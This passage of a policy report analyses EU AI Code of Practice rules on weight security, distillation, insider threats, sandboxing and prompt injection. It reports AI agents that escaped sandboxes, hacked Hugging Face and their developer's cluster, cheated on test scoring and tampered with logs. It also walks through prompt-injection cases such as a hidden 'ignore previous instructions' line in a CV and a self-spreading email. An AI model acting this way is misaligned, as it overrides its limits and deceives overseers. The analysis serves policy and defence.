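Automatic blocking matters most for fast leaks, which can finish before anyone has read the alert. Rinberg and colleagues point out that ten thousand compromised servers could each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights at once, so a limit on each server is not enough without a limit on the total. Very slow leaks are less of a threat, since the model may be out of date before the thief has all of it. The 116 days in the example is almost as long as the four months by which open models trail closed ones on Epoch AI's index, so the stolen model might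 be little better than one the thief could download for free.

### Substitutes and stages

The EU Code gives rate limiting only as an example, so a signatory can choose another way to harden its interfaces. Most of the other measures are stricter, but Measure 6.2 lets signatories deviate from them, for instance because of their "organisational context and digital infrastructure", if they implement alternatives that achieve the same objectives. Measure 7.3 requires them to justify each alternative in the Model Report, the document on a model's risks and safeguards that they give the AI Office.

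A developer could easily justify keeping its keys in a hardware security module, a separate locked-down device made for that purpose, instead of on a trusted platform module (TPM). Brown and colleagues' preferred defence would be harder to justify. They hide a watermark in the weights that records where and when the developer deployed that copy. The watermark survived ordinary further training, but they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. It can help a company trace a leak, but it can't replace access controls because it doesn't stop anyone from copying the file.

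The wording of the objectives affects how good a substitute must be. Almost all the objectives in Appendix 4.2 require "prevention", for example of unauthorised access to weights during use, but the one behind rate limiting requires only "reduction of the risk" of exfiltration. Under a literal reading, a company that replaces confidential computing must find something that prevents unauthorised access altogether, which confidential computing itself can't guarantee. The AI Office would do better to ask whether the substitute works at least as well as the listed measure against the attackers in the Security Goal.

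The EU Code doesn't require the AI Office to approve a substitute control in advance. A signatory normally has to submit its Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market, and by then the weights may have been in storage for months. If the AI Office finds the substitute inadequate, it can demand better protection, but the weights may already have been stolen.

Measure 6.2 also lets signatories introduce the required controls in stages as the model's capabilities grow. A developer might protect its first checkpoints with network controls and encryption, and add confidential computing once tests show that the model can help with serious cyberattacks. This saves money on models that turn out to be harmless. However, a thief with enough computing power may be able to finish training a stolen checkpoint, so developers should base the stages on what a checkpoint could do after further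 training as well as on its current capabilities.

### Secrets other than weights

Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 set out protections for "unreleased model parameters". The glossary doesn't define "unreleased", but it must mean that the developer hasn't published the weights, because the duties in Commitment 6 last until the weights are publicly available for download or securely deleted. Those duties therefore still apply when customers can use a model only through a chatbot, although a company might argue that this counts as releasing it.

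The word "parameters" is a more serious restriction, because a rival could also gain a great deal from the training code, the recipe for the training data or the notes on which experiments failed. The general controls of Appendix 4.1 partly protect this material because it is on the same corporate network. But the registry, the encryption with keys on a TPM and the rules on memory apply only to weights. Recital 115 of the AI Act, by contrast, mentions algorithms and data sets alongside weights.

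A signatory could have to report a theft that these controls weren't designed to prevent. Measure 9.3 requires a signatory to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches include exfiltration, which the glossary defines as access to or transfer of "weights or associated assets of a model" from secure storage, and training code could well count as an associated asset.

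The argument that Commitment 6 covers algorithmic secrets anyway is weak. It relies on the commitment's requirement of adequate protection for models, which signatories must interpret in light of systemic risk. But the commitment is about risks from the signatory's own models, and a model that a thief trains with stolen methods is a different model. If the EU wants developers to guard their methods as closely as their weights, it should say so in the appendix.

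Such secrets are also harder to protect, because engineers discuss them in their daily work. The commentator thezvi claims in *AI #192* that security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, the company's internal chat, through flaws in third-party software, but does not say what they read there. A company's chat is an obvious place to look for research ideas, and limits on outgoing data would not detect a few copied paragraphs.

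### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer might use it, for example, to make a small, cheap version of its own large model. A competitor can also do it without permission or access to the weights, by sending a rival's model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Brown and colleagues note that copies made through queries alone are usually worse than the original, but such a copy may still be good enough to sell.

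The controls on weights barely affect this. The competitor uses the service as a customer does, so there is no encryption to break. A rate limit designed against weight theft is also far too high to prevent it. For example, a million answers of 1,000 words each come to about 6 gigabytes of plain text, which could be sent in under two hours at 1 megabyte a second.

Developers and governments complained repeatedly about model distillation in 2026. In September, the NSA, FBI and CISA said that six firms based in China had run large campaigns against the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). On 30 September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign that began on 1 July and aimed to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the text a model generates before it answers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI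 Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* reports that OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi. Anthropic had already made similar accusations against Moonshot, Alibaba and others.

These accusations come from competitors, and OpenAI couldn't determine whether all the operators it observed belonged together. But independent evidence shows that such weaknesses exist. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers at Xint found a flaw in an OpenAI process that could have made distillation cheaper.

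Whether the EU Code covers distillation depends on what "unauthorised access" and "model theft" mean in Commitment 6. The glossary defines neither term. A developer could argue that opening thousands of accounts in breach of its terms amounts to unauthorised access. The appendices support the opposite reading, because they protect parameters, while a distiller collects answers that the service is meant to give. OpenAI itself stressed that the operators had not broken its encryption or compromised a database. Developers have a stronger case over hidden reasoning, which they don't offer to customers. But none of the measures in Appendices 4.1 to 4.3 mentions it, so a signatory that did nothing about distillation could plausibly claim to have met them all.

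OpenAI argues that distillation is also a safety problem, because the copy can have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Under the exemption in Commitment 6, the duty to protect a closed model's weights ends once open models catch up, so if distillation helps them do that, it also makes the duty end sooner. Nobody has shown publicly how much distillation contributed to Kimi, an open model.

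Stronger security at the developer would only partly prevent distillation. A provider can close suspicious accounts and limit each customer's queries. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but calls the purchase of other people's conversations an "elusive vector". If an app built on Claude sold its chat logs to one of Anthropic's competitors, Anthropic would have seen only a customer asking ordinary questions.

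### The record so far

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of independent experts, identified no confirmed public case of weight theft from a frontier developer as of December 2025. The 2026 incidents described above aren't confirmed cases either. In the Hugging Face breach, the attacker compromised internal datasets and credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models, but was still investigating whether the attacker had taken data from customers or partners. OpenAI later concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. The campaign that OpenAI linked to Moonshot took reasoning rather than weights.

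A lack of known thefts is weak evidence that the controls work. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice, and an intelligence service that had stolen a model would be unlikely to announce it. Victims also have reasons to keep quiet. A signatory to the EU Code that discovered a theft would have to report it to the AI Office, but the Code preserves commercial confidentiality for such information, so the public might not hear of it.

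## Insiders, and models that act as insiders

The controls on weights mainly stop people who have no right to them, but an insider already has some access. The EU Code's glossary defines insider threats as hostile operations by people, AI models or AI systems "with access to sensitive organisational resources". It also includes accidental leaks of a model. Its examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and models that exfiltrate themselves.

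The glossary limits the skill and backing of outside attackers, but not of insiders. An intelligence service that hacks a signatory from abroad counts at most as an "other expected" threat actor, which the signatory might leave out of its Security Goal. But if the same service recruits one of the signatory's researchers, she is an insider, and the goal has to cover her.

Anthropic has signed the code but acknowledges that it can't yet stop the most capable insiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which places "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of the company's ASL-3 security standard. Since signatories may introduce defences in stages, Anthropic may still comply if its goal includes stopping these insiders and it is working towards that. Nothing in the glossary justifies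 leaving them out of the goal.

### The four measures

Appendix 4.4 begins with background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control this access. These checks depend on a risky person's past revealing the risk. They might catch an applicant once convicted of selling trade secrets, but the appendix doesn't require the company to repeat them, so they do little about an engineer whom a rival bribes in her third year. Delaney and colleagues consider foreign agents difficult to catch even with world-class vetting.

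Signatories must also train staff to recognise and report insider threats. This assumes that colleagues notice the warning signs, such as a teammate repeatedly asking for checkpoints he doesn't need, and that somebody acts on their reports, though the appendix doesn't specify who. Neither training nor background checks would help much if an engineer accidentally uploaded a checkpoint to a public folder. The registry and copying alerts in Appendix 4.2 are more useful in that case.

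The third measure, against self-exfiltration, is to put sandboxes around models. A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one), where a model can run code without touching the rest of the company's network. If the model deletes every file, the company can throw the virtual machine away and start another. The measure works only if the model can't find a way out, which becomes less certain as models get better at finding software flaws.

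Sabotage of training gets only one measure, a check of the training data for signs of tampering. Suppose an insider wants the company's next model to approve code with a particular security flaw. If he adds hundreds of examples to the training data, a check may find them. But he could leave the data untouched and instead alter the program that scores the model's answers during training, so that approving the flaw earns a high score. Delaney and colleagues list further targets, including the training code, the safety evaluations and the AI models that grade other models. They warn that the effects could compound over time and be difficult to detect.

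The appendix's objective also mentions sabotage of a model's "use", which a check of training data can't reveal. For example, rereading a customer service model's training data wouldn't show that someone had altered its instructions.

AI models make this gap more serious. Delaney and colleagues expect models that automate AI research to need extensive access to a company's code, training infrastructure and computing power. That is nearly everything a saboteur needs. The four measures are only a minimum, because a signatory's defences must also meet its Security Goal. A signatory whose models write its training code could hardly argue that checking data is enough to meet that goal.

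### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the trouble came from a research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a shared internal service that could reach the internet. The agents escaped the sandboxes by exploiting flaws in that service.

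The agents were looking for answers to the test. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might host solutions and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says its agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They obtained credentials and limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one server to administrative access across several clusters (groups of connected machines).

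The agents also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July, they gained administrator access to a research cluster and obtained tokens for the service that stores the company's passwords, keys and other secrets. Earlier, they had replaced trusted test software with a version they controlled, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other test had run it. A check of training data would not have detected any of this. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or products.

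In the other case disclosed that July, Anthropic's Claude models entered three companies' systems because evaluations were misconfigured, which is a more ordinary kind of failure. A developer can connect even an excellent sandbox to the wrong network, and Appendix 4.4 doesn't require anyone to check the settings before a test begins.

### Weeks of warning signs

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own network. A day later, investigators found that credentials OpenAI's agents had collected matched some that Hugging Face had already replaced after the breach. OpenAI (2026) made its involvement public on 21 July.

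Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signals and failed to act on them. OpenAI's own timeline supports this:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet | The significance did not reach the leaders responsible for the July response |
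| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the package service | Took the service offline, revoked agents' credentials and fixed the known flaws |
| 7 July | | Resumed the tests |

In the late May entry, staff saw an agent do something it shouldn't, which is close to what the training measure in Appendix 4.4 is meant to achieve. But the warning didn't reach the people who could have stopped the tests. This could happen even at a company that trained every employee to spot insiders.

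Outside investigators examined only part of this history. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The account of the earlier warnings and the later attack on OpenAI's cluster therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how these events are presented. Much of that account is unflattering to the company, however, which makes it more credible.

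In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, they had a method for cheating on every task. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. The isolation had failed between the sandboxes as well as around them. Tampering with logs also directly threatens oversight, because security staff rely on logs to find out what an agent has done.

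Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to join, but it continued without them. The appendix would require training human employees to report such a scheme, but it has no similar requirement for models.

### What OpenAI changed

By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the prototype. It moved the weights to restricted storage and removed the copies that researchers had been using. It also removed the package service from the test environment and began requiring virtual machines for high-risk code, with two independent layers of network isolation.

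OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, at least when models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training by reward). The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company also paused some training and is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

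OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI used what it learned from investigating the July attack to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. They may do worse against a new kind of attack, or against a model that doesn't write its plans down.

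### Leaving the sandbox without the weights

An agent that escapes a sandbox doesn't normally take its weights with it. The sandbox only carries out the model's commands, while the weights stay on the machines that run the model. OpenAI could therefore halt its agents by stopping the tests. If the model had copied its weights to a server abroad, it could have kept running there even after OpenAI shut down all its own machines. OpenAI mentions quarantining the prototype's weights but does not report that agents copied any.

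The EU Code's wording fits the theft of weights much better than it fits agents escaping a sandbox while the weights stay in place. Appendix 4.4 requires sandboxes for "reduction of the risk of model self-exfiltration". On a literal reading, a sandbox meets that objective even if it lets agents attack another company, as long as the weights don't leave.

The attack on OpenAI's own cluster comes closer to self-exfiltration, because the glossary counts accessing weights or associated assets as exfiltration, as well as transferring them. If the agents could open a storage area that held weights or training code, that would arguably be self-exfiltration even if they copied nothing.

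Samwald and colleagues can also be read more broadly, because they require protection against insider threats in general and the glossary includes hostile operations by AI models. The glossary treats self-exfiltration as a hostile operation whatever the model's reasons, so "hostile" is better understood as describing the act. The objection that the agents weren't hostile, because they were trying to get test answers and had no apparent intent to harm anyone, is therefore weak.

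A better objection is that Commitment 6 covers only unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft. Agents that take over a signatory's research cluster plausibly gain unauthorised access, but their attack on Hugging Face targets another company's servers, not the signatory's model. The broader reading is therefore much more convincing for what the agents did to OpenAI than for what they did to Hugging Face.

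That attack fits better under Commitment 5, which covers safety mitigations. Loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks are among the four risks that every signatory must assess, and the mitigations must keep those risks acceptable. But Commitment 5 gives only examples of mitigations, and they don't include containing a model during tests.

Because the sandbox rule belongs to Commitment 6, it lapses once anyone can download a more capable model. That may make sense for theft but not for break-outs, because a freely available model doesn't make a company's own agents any less able to attack others.

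The Code's testing rules make containment even more important. Appendix 3 requires signatories to bring out a model's full capabilities and to give evaluators the version with the fewest safety mitigations. This is sensible because testing a model that refuses to cooperate reveals little about what a thief could do with it. But OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its ordinary products. Good tests therefore remove some of the best protection, and containment depends more on the sandbox. The Code should have given sandboxes a wider objective, such as preventing a model from acting outside its assigned environment.

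### Five days to report a breach

The reporting rules have less of this problem. Measure 9.3 applies when the involvement of a signatory's model leads, directly or indirectly, to one of several kinds of harm. These expressly include cyberattacks, so an agent's break-in can be reportable even if no weights are exfiltrated.

| Harm | Deadline for the initial report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
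| Serious cybersecurity breach, including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks" | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the signatory's response, while a root cause analysis can follow later. The signatory must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of that. Under Recital (j), reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report early.

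OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so under these rules its initial report was due by 25 July, and an update would have been due by 22 August at the latest. Delaney and colleagues note that the AI Act doesn't expressly say whether purely internal use is in scope, although the Code defines "use" to include use by the signatory. OpenAI might have objected that the prototype was never on the market, but this wouldn't have helped much, because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and was already on sale. OpenAI tested Sol with fewer safeguards, but the glossary treats versions with different safeguards as versions of the same model.

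The harder case is OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that its package service had been compromised during its own tests. Measure 9.3 doesn't require the victim to be another company. If this was a "serious" breach, the report was due on 10 July, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could argue that an outage on a research system wasn't serious, and the Code doesn't define the word for this purpose. Even then, it might count as a "near miss", in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses don't trigger the five-day deadline, but they can oblige a signatory to reassess its framework or update its Model Report.

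A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident also gives more time to companies that are slow to notice one. Nine days passed between the break-in and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were involved, and none of them counted toward the deadline. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring intrusion detection on all networks and devices, but OpenAI had monitoring tools and still missed its agents' involvement during those nine days.

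The Financial Express reported that the EU was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic after the hacks. The talks don't show whether either company filed a report on time, and any reports may stay confidential. The Commission couldn't have fined anyone for a late report in July, because its enforcement powers had not yet taken effect.

### Reporting on insiders before an incident

Incident reports come after the damage is done. Model Reports are normally due only when a model goes on the market, so a prototype that stays inside the company may never have one. Even models that are eventually announced can be used internally for a long time first. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

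Delaney and colleagues propose regular reports on such models, in a format designed to suit the EU Code and the laws of California and New York. A developer would present evidence on the means, motive and opportunity of both AI models and human insiders: whether they could cause serious harm, whether they would want to, and whether anything would stop them.

| | AI models | Human insiders |
|---|---|---|
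| Means | Hacking ability; ability to hide reasoning or detect tests | How much more the internal model helps them than public ones do |
| Motive | Behaviour when a model believes nobody is watching; past cheating | Vetting, security violations, numbers of staff flagged |
| Opportunity | Permissions, monitoring, attempts to defeat the controls | Numbers of people with each kind of access; limits on copying; approval by several people |

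Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm to weaken first, because models keep improving. Arguments that it lacks the opportunity are strongest when the developer regularly attacks its own controls, for example by training a model to attempt sabotage and checking whether the monitors catch it. The EU Code requires a version of this for people, "periodic personnel integrity testing" (Appendix 4.5), but has no equivalent for models that act as insiders.

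They think motive will matter most in the long run, because a sufficiently capable model in wide use may have both the means and the opportunity. Motive is the hardest of the three to measure, since models sometimes only pretend to share their developers' aims. A search for malice could also easily have missed the danger in the July incident, because the agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test.

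The evidence on human insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public list of who can access the weights and how the company monitors them would be very useful to a spy. Evidence about models would be easier to publish in summary, though Delaney and colleagues suggest removing details that a misbehaving AI could exploit.

Under the proposal, a developer would report every three months, and within 14 days if an incident or a more capable model seriously undermined its earlier argument that internal use was safe. The proposal also sets a deliberately low bar for mentioning odd behaviour, so OpenAI's observation from late May would have belonged in a report. But 14 days is too long for incidents that develop this fast. If OpenAI had treated its discovery of 5 July as such an incident, the new report would have been due on 19 July, six days after the agents' activity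 involving Hugging Face had ended.

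## Jailbreaks and prompt injection in the EU rules

Jailbreaks and prompt injection require only text and target a model that customers are already using, whereas thieves and insiders target the developer.

### How planted text becomes an instruction

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains the attack with software that helps recruiters sort job applications. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and published the article in December 2025. His example works like this:

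1. The software company writes an instruction for the model, asking it to score whether a CV meets the requirements.
2. A candidate adds a hidden line to her CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve her for interview.
3. The software extracts the text of the CV and pastes it below the company's instruction. A recruiter wouldn't notice white letters on a white page, but extracted text has no colour.
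4. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next token.
5. The software treats the model's answer as an honest score, and the candidate gets her interview.

The attack succeeds at the fourth step because the model has no separate channel for instructions, so the company's sentence and the candidate's sentence both influence the prediction. Developers try to separate the different parts of the text by putting markers around them and training the model to give some parts more weight. This helps, but the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and the model follows them only because of its training, which the right wording may overcome.

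The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and alludes to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form, such as in the surname box, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never treats a surname as a command. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be prevented in a similar way.

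A strict separation would also make assistants less useful. A user might say "do whatever Anna asks in her last email", and the assistant should follow the instructions in that email. It has to work out whose instructions to follow for which task, which is much harder than telling two types of text apart.

### Attacks by the user and attacks on the user

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
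| Who writes the hostile text | The user | A third party whose text the model reads |
| Who usually suffers | People outside the conversation | The user or the user's employer |
| What the text asks for | Something the model should refuse to everyone | Often something the model should do for its user |
| What gives the attack away | The content of the request | The source of the request |

The last row shows why defences against jailbreaks may do little against injection. A developer can train a model to refuse to give anyone a nerve agent recipe. But forwarding ten invoices is an ordinary task for an office assistant and becomes an attack only because a stranger asked for it, so a filter that looks for dangerous content would not catch it.

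Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, see a similar weakness in the safeguards that the EU Code suggests. They argue that filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request and much less well when harm builds up over a long series of actions. In their example, an attacker who hijacked an agent that advises people on money or health could have it give sensible answers while gradually steering users' decisions, so that no single exchange looked harmful.

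The two attacks can also overlap, since planted text may contain a jailbreak. For example, text on a web page could cause a coding agent to write malware that it would refuse to write for its user.

### What the EU Code requires

Measure 5.1 (Samwald et al.) requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model further on examples chosen to weaken its refusals, perhaps through a service that lets customers adapt the model to their own data. Signatories must also consider how they release the model. A filter on a company's own servers doesn't help once people can download the weights and run the model without it.

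The measure lists eight example mitigations and leaves the choice to the signatory. Some could help against prompt injection. An input filter could check for planted instructions as well as dangerous questions, and the "tools for other actors" could include a detector that a travel agency runs on web pages before its booking agent reads them. But a signatory that provides neither can still comply if its other mitigations are adequate.

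Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test their safety mitigations, including under adversarial pressure, with techniques that are at least state of the art. They must consider whether anyone has already got around a mitigation and how likely it is to become less effective. The more a signatory relies on a mitigation to claim that a risk is acceptable, the more thorough the tests must be. A signatory that argues its model refuses to help with bioweapons must test those refusals thoroughly, but they matter less if it argues that the model knows too little biology to help anyone. A signatory that never relies on its prompt injection defences for such a claim therefore has little duty to test them.

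Appendix 1.3.3 lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a possible source of systemic risk. This phrase describes jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks well, but prompt injection only in part. For example, when an injected instruction makes an assistant forward invoices, the attacker has no guardrail to remove if the assistant is already allowed to forward emails.

Measure 7.1 comes closest in the EU Code to addressing how prompt injection works. It requires a signatory to state in its Model Report how it intends the model to "prioritise different kinds of principles and instructions". The signatory therefore has to decide whose instruction the model should follow when a web page contradicts the user. But the measure covers only intentions, so a company could write that text from web pages never counts as an instruction, then sell a model that often obeys it. The AI Office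 could at least compare the statement with test results.

Except for the reporting duty, these provisions fall under risk assessment or safety mitigations, so signatories don't have to name the attackers they expect, although they must do so in a Security Goal. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to match the skills of the "misuse actors" in the signatory's own risk scenarios, so a signatory whose scenarios include only unskilled attackers can limit its tests to unskilled attacks.

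### Whether "adversarial pressure" includes injection

On a narrow reading, Measure 5.1 doesn't cover prompt injection. Both of its examples involve someone who controls the conversation or the training and tries to remove the model's restrictions. The drafters could easily have added prompt injection, since the term was about three years old when they finished and they listed tool use among the capabilities that can create systemic risk. The measure also requires *mitigations* to withstand pressure, so a signatory with no defence against planted instructions could argue that it has no mitigation to which the requirement applies.

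The broader reading relies on "e.g.", which introduces examples rather than a complete list. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page is plainly an adversary. Recital (i) requires signatories to interpret the measures in light of their purpose, and Appendix 3.2 requires them to test models with the tools the models are expected to have. Signatories that test a model with a browser should expect it to encounter hostile web pages.

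The broader reading is better. If a model refuses to write malware when its user asks but complies when a web page contains the same request, its refusal isn't robust in any ordinary sense. The point about missing mitigations is harder to answer, but mitigations must also be "appropriate", meaning suitable and necessary. If prompt injection creates a systemic risk, a signatory without a suitable mitigation for it is in breach, however robust its other mitigations are.

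The European Commission has given little guidance on this. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* cites several clauses of the EU Code that apply to agents, but not the one on removing guardrails. That omission proves little, because the Commission offers the clauses as examples and also leaves out the item on models' capability to use tools, which obviously concerns agents.

### One mailbox or a million

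A prompt injection in an email could make an assistant send a user's entire mailbox to a stranger and then delete it. Measure 5.1 requires the signatory to guard against this only if the risk is systemic. Under Appendix 1.2.1, a systemic risk has three essential characteristics: it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain.

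The loss of one mailbox fails the second test, however bad it is for the owner. The first test is also hard to meet, because much weaker models are vulnerable to injection too. Advanced models differ in how much damage they can do once hijacked. Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawyers still disagree about the Act's definition of systemic risk, including whether all its criteria must be met. But a single private loss would be a weak case under any of the criteria.

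The answer changes if the attack spreads. Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward it to everyone in the user's address book. If each user has 100 contacts, 10% of those contacts use an assistant built on the same model, and 20% of those assistants follow the instruction, then each hijacked assistant hijacks two more on average. If the address books didn't overlap, the twentieth round alone would hijack about a million assistants.

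If the developer reduces the share of assistants that obey from 20% to 5%, each hijacked assistant hijacks only 0.5 others on average, and the attack dies out. Some users still lose their mailboxes, but the defence has removed the systemic risk. Measure 5.1 could therefore require a signatory to stop the attack from spreading and still leave individual users exposed.

Prompt injection is relevant to at least two of the four risks that signatories must always assess. An attacker who hijacked thousands of companies' coding agents could use them to break into those companies, which would be a large-scale cyberattack. The hijacked adviser described by Gardhouse and colleagues could be a case of harmful manipulation if it had millions of users. Loss of control is a weaker fit. A user whose assistant obeys a stranger has lost control of it in the everyday sense, but the causes that Samwald and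 colleagues list, such as self-replication and power-seeking, mostly concern the model's own behavior.

The reporting rules may apply to smaller cases than Measure 5.1 does. Measure 9.3 covers serious cybersecurity breaches and infringements of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, which plausibly include data protection law. If a prompt injection in an email made a hospital's assistant leak patient records, the signatory might have to report an incident it had no clear duty to prevent. It would first have to hear about the leak, probably from the hospital or the company that built the assistant. Measure 9.1 requires signatories to make such reports easier by telling these companies about any direct reporting channels.

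### Injection against the developer's own agents

Prompt injection falls under the EU Code's security rules in one situation. An agent that an AI company uses internally would in effect be a trusted insider if compromised, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that attackers may hijack such agents to steal models and code.

For example, a signatory's coding agent might read the documentation of a free software library before installing it. An attacker could plant an instruction there to copy access keys to an outside server. If the agent could read those keys and followed the instruction, the attacker would have a way into the systems that store the weights. Because the EU Code counts hostile AI systems as insiders, the signatory's Security Goal has to cover this attack whether the company classes it as an insider or an outsider threat.

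The listed controls were clearly written with people in mind. Appendix 4.1 requires email filters against phishing, the nearest human equivalent of prompt injection, but a filter that looks for suspicious links and attachments may well let through a plain sentence addressed to an AI. Sandboxes would limit the damage if they kept the agent away from the keys. The listed controls are only a minimum, so a company whose agents read outside material should add its own defences.

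### Article 15(5) of the AI Act

Article 15(5) of the AI Act comes closer to describing prompt injection, though it doesn't name it either. It requires high-risk systems to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it performs. A job candidate does this if she hides an instruction to the recruiter's software in her CV. Jailbreaks fit this description less well, because the attacker is usually an authorised user. Gardhouse and colleagues, however, read Article 15 more broadly, as protecting a system's safeguards against users as well as third parties. Measure 5.1 names jailbreaking, but whether it covers prompt injection is open to interpretation.

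Article 15(5) then lists attacks that providers must address "where appropriate". They include data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality, and inputs designed to make the model err, which the Act calls "adversarial examples or model evasion". Prompt injection would have to fall under the last of these, but the technical meaning of "adversarial examples" is narrower. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes them as legitimate data with subtle changes that trick a model into a wrong prediction. Its example is a slightly altered image that looks almost the same to a person but that the model labels a gibbon. Injected text, such as the sentence in the CV, needs no such distortion, because the model can read it correctly and still err by following it as an instruction.

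A provider could make only a weak argument that this difference keeps injection off the list, because the Act's description covers any input designed to cause a mistake, and approving an unqualified candidate is a mistake. People who turn the article into practical guidance also read it broadly. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) gives companies compliance questions, including whether they have protocols against "adversarial examples and white-fonting attacks". White-fonting means hiding white text in a document, as the candidate did. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) translates the same part of the article as "adversarial input", which easily includes injection. Neither reading binds a court, but even if the list excluded injection, the general duty of resilience would still apply.

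A more serious criticism is that the list is out of date. Gardhouse and colleagues consider it poorly suited to agents because it focuses on tampering with data, models or inputs at specific points, while a hijacked agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find shortcomings in the Act's provisions for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They interpret robustness and cybersecurity as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. Their interpretation should cover the recruitment software even if it works correctly for every other candidate.

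The main limit is that Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, so the same hidden sentence could be a legal problem for the provider of recruitment software but not for the provider of an ordinary email assistant. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would extend the duty to some general-purpose assistants. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, such an assistant would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer wouldn't be enough if the provider's other materials suggested that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. A provider that sells its assistant to personnel departments for screening applicants could then hardly avoid Article 15. A provider that consistently excludes such uses could still avoid it, even though its users would be just as exposed to hostile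 emails.

The duty also doesn't apply yet. An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for many high-risk systems were due to start.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
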